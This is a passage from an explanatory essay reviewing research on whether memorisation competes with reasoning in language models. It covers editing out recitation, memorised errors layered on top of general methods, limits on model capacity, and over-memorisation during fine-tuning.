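Merullo and colleagues report that the model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions with a source, 74–86% on facts from memory, 66–74% on mathematics and 3–16% on recitation.

In one maths word problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original model and found all three numbers, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

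The percentages of accuracy retained make the logic results look a little better than they are. On a task with two possible answers, a model that had lost all its ability would still get about half right by guessing. The original model scored 54% on spotting invalid arguments, so guessing alone would have preserved 93% of its accuracy. The results on lying and on true-or-false expressions are better evidence, because the model scored well above 50% both before and after the edit.

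The edit did not make the model reason noticeably better. The gain of 4.8 points on true-or-false expressions could be due to chance, since the task has only 250 questions. Average accuracy across all 27 reasoning tasks fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that memorised text was holding the model back. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text (perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8), which could have hidden a benefit to reasoning.

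The same team did find a benefit in an image-recognition network that they had deliberately trained with wrong labels on 10% of the images. After a similar edit, accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, and the network gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled training images, up from 10.5%. Memorising the wrong labels had made the network less accurate. Storing a correct fact or a page of a novel in a language model is different because the stored text does not contradict what the model needs to learn.

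The model's arithmetic got worse, but it is unclear why. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may use a precise method that most text does not require. Either would produce low average curvature, because ordinary text contains few sums, and Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which is right. Their results therefore do not establish that the model does arithmetic by recall.

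The edit also affected rare facts most. Accuracy at naming company heads fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. The rare facts are the kind that Feldman argues a model has to memorise.

The study is encouraging for Karpathy's cognitive core in one respect, because the method removed most recitation and left much of the logic intact. But it also removed a good deal of arithmetic, which a model that looks up its facts would still need. Such a model could use a calculator for arithmetic, but the method also impaired object counting.

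### Memorised errors on top of a general method

Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that recitation and logic depend on partly separate components. By contrast, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that memorised answers depended on the mechanisms for reasoning. They trained small models from scratch on four-digit addition and on two-hop questions, with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. A model could fit those wrong answers only by memorising them.

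The models learned the general method first. After 4,000 training steps, the addition model gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. It then began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

The model still worked out the correct answer internally, then replaced it with the memorised one. The researchers used the logit lens to look for the first digit of the answer. One layer before the end, they found the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

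In the two-hop task, the researchers tested whether recalling memorised answers depended on the general method. A model asked for the crush of Adam's mentor has to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but it could in principle recall a memorised wrong answer directly from the question. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became much less likely to give the memorised answer, though the effect on correct answers was larger.

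The addition model's general method worked without the memorised errors, although those errors had depended on it. When the researchers restored the activity of the upper layers to what it had been before memorisation began, the model largely stopped giving the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

This also makes it easier to reconcile the study with Merullo and colleagues' findings. Recitation may use general mechanisms in the lower layers and add something specific to the passage in the upper layers. Editing the upper layers could then remove the specific part and leave the rest intact. This is only a plausible reading, since Du and colleagues studied models with four or eight layers and wrong answers to short questions, not long passages of prose. They also kept the share of wrong answers low and note that general ability eventually collapses as that share rises.

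*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) traces larger models' answers back to training documents. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a particular document counted slightly more in training. The study compares factual questions with reasoning questions in two models, the larger of which has 35 billion parameters.

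Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones. Influence also varied more between documents for factual questions, as one would expect if a few documents contain the fact. When two reasoning questions required the same procedure with different numbers, documents that influenced the answer to one tended to influence the answer to the other. The researchers conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents instead of retrieving answers.

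The results are evidence against the idea that these models answered reasoning questions mainly by recalling individual documents. They do not rule out some memorisation in reasoning, because a procedure found in many documents would give each one only a small measured influence. Influence functions also give only estimates, and the researchers applied them to a sample of the training documents, which may not have included the source of a given answer.

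These results don't necessarily conflict with Merullo and colleagues' finding that arithmetic depends on rarely used components, because the two studies measure different things. For example, a model could learn from thousands of documents that 7 × 8 is 56 and store this in a component it uses only for multiplication.

The evidence that memorisation and reasoning share mechanisms is good in small models and indirect in large ones. Recall seems to depend more on general processing than the reverse. This makes it possible to remove recitation without destroying reasoning, but we can't assume that a given method will do so.

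### Competition for capacity

A network's parameters can store only a limited amount, so facts and general methods might compete for space. Barron and White (2025) studied this with very small models in *Too Big to Think*. They trained the models on all additions and subtractions of two single digits except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, and tested them ten times on each of these four. In a separate experiment, the models had to memorise the capitals of 50 countries or states.

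The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, got all 40 attempts at the held-out sums right but recalled only 8.2% of the capitals. Three larger models, the largest with 10.6 million parameters, recalled every capital and got none of the 40 attempts right. Barron and White conclude that a model with too little space to memorise has to learn the structure of the task, while a larger one can store the examples instead.

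Barron and White describe the smallest model's success as narrow extrapolation, not evidence of a general method. The 40 attempts were repeats of four questions, and the researchers reported each model's best result over the course of training. On new problems with numbers up to 19, the same model got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right.

When the models trained on arithmetic and capitals together, the smallest got 31% of additions, 39% of subtractions and 2% of capitals right. The next larger model recalled 88% of the capitals, down from 100% when it trained on capitals alone, and its accuracy on addition fell from 98% to 95%. This is direct evidence that facts and arithmetic can compete for capacity.

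Competition of this kind cannot explain why the two largest models got every held-out sum wrong, since they had room for everything in both training sets. The largest still got them all wrong after 1.5 million training steps. A better explanation is that the model can easily memorise only 196 sums, so training does not push it to find the rule. In the grokking experiments, too, the rule replaced memorisation only once there were enough examples. If this is right, using more varied examples would fix the problem much better than using a smaller model.

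Even a whole novel takes up only a tiny part of a large language model's capacity, so memorising a few books cannot crowd out much else. All the rare facts in a training corpus could take up far more, which matters most for small models, such as those designed to run on a phone. Karpathy's proposal is therefore more likely to help a small model reason well for its size than to make the strongest models reason better.

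Larger models in the same family usually memorise more and also reason better, as the results on *The Great Gatsby* and on two-hop questions showed for the Llama models. More memorisation therefore does not always mean worse reasoning. The two could still compete within a model of fixed size, but comparing models of different sizes would not settle this, because a larger model has more room for both. To test it, researchers would have to train models of the same size on the same worked problems, with different amounts of factual text added.

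### Competition at the moment of answering

Even a model with plenty of capacity can recall an answer when it should work one out. The clearest evidence from large models is that they were more likely to get an altered riddle wrong if they could recite the original. In Du and colleagues' addition model, a memorised answer replaces a correct one in the last layer, which shows how this can happen inside a network.

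In both cases, the model may have the right method and fail to use it. That is less serious than never having learned the method, and it calls for a different remedy. The model could keep the memorised answer if it learned when that answer applies. Branwen's argument is about an earlier stage, in which memorisation prevents training from finding the right method. The star-graph models failed in this way, because they memorised the first step of each path and never learned to choose it. Du and colleagues' models, however, learned the method before they memorised the errors.

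Fine-tuning can make a model rely more heavily on particular solutions. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics problems. The table compares the model's accuracy after three passes and after ten.

| Test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
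| Average of six less similar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |

The seven extra passes made hardly any difference on GSM8K, although the model's perplexity on the reference solutions was more than four times as high. The researchers call this over-memorisation. A problem can have several valid solutions, and the model gave high probability to the one it preferred and low probability to the others. It could therefore still reach the right answer while predicting the reference solution badly.

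However, after ten passes, adding sentences that should not affect the answer, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", lowered accuracy by an average of 4.0 points, compared with 1.5 after three passes. The model also gave less varied answers, so it benefited less from several attempts at the same problem. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, as the results with 256 attempts showed.

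These losses are small, and some are uncertain. The 1.7-point difference in the second row could be due to chance, since it is based on about 1,300 questions. Nearly half of the total fall on the six less similar tests comes from one set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the model's answers were probably in a form that the scoring did not accept. Without this test, the average fall is 1.2 points instead of 2.1, and the model improved on one of the remaining tests.

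Ruan and colleagues also repaired the damage without further training, by averaging the parameter changes from the third and tenth passes. The combined model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six other tests, better than either version alone. In another experiment, they gave less weight to tokens the model already knew well by multiplying each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token. After ten passes, this model matched the ordinary one on GSM8K and averaged 60.9% on the other tests, so training for many passes did not have to make it worse at unfamiliar problems.

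The evidence that recall competes with reasoning when a model answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two compete for capacity in large models. However, most of the evidence for competition during answering comes from models' answers, not from directly changing what they remember. Researchers could test for this competition by applying Merullo and colleagues' edit to a model that recites well-known riddles, then giving it both the original and altered versions. If recall had been displacing correct answers, the edited model should do worse on the original riddles and better on the altered ones. If it did worse on both, the edit would have removed something the model also needs for reasoning.
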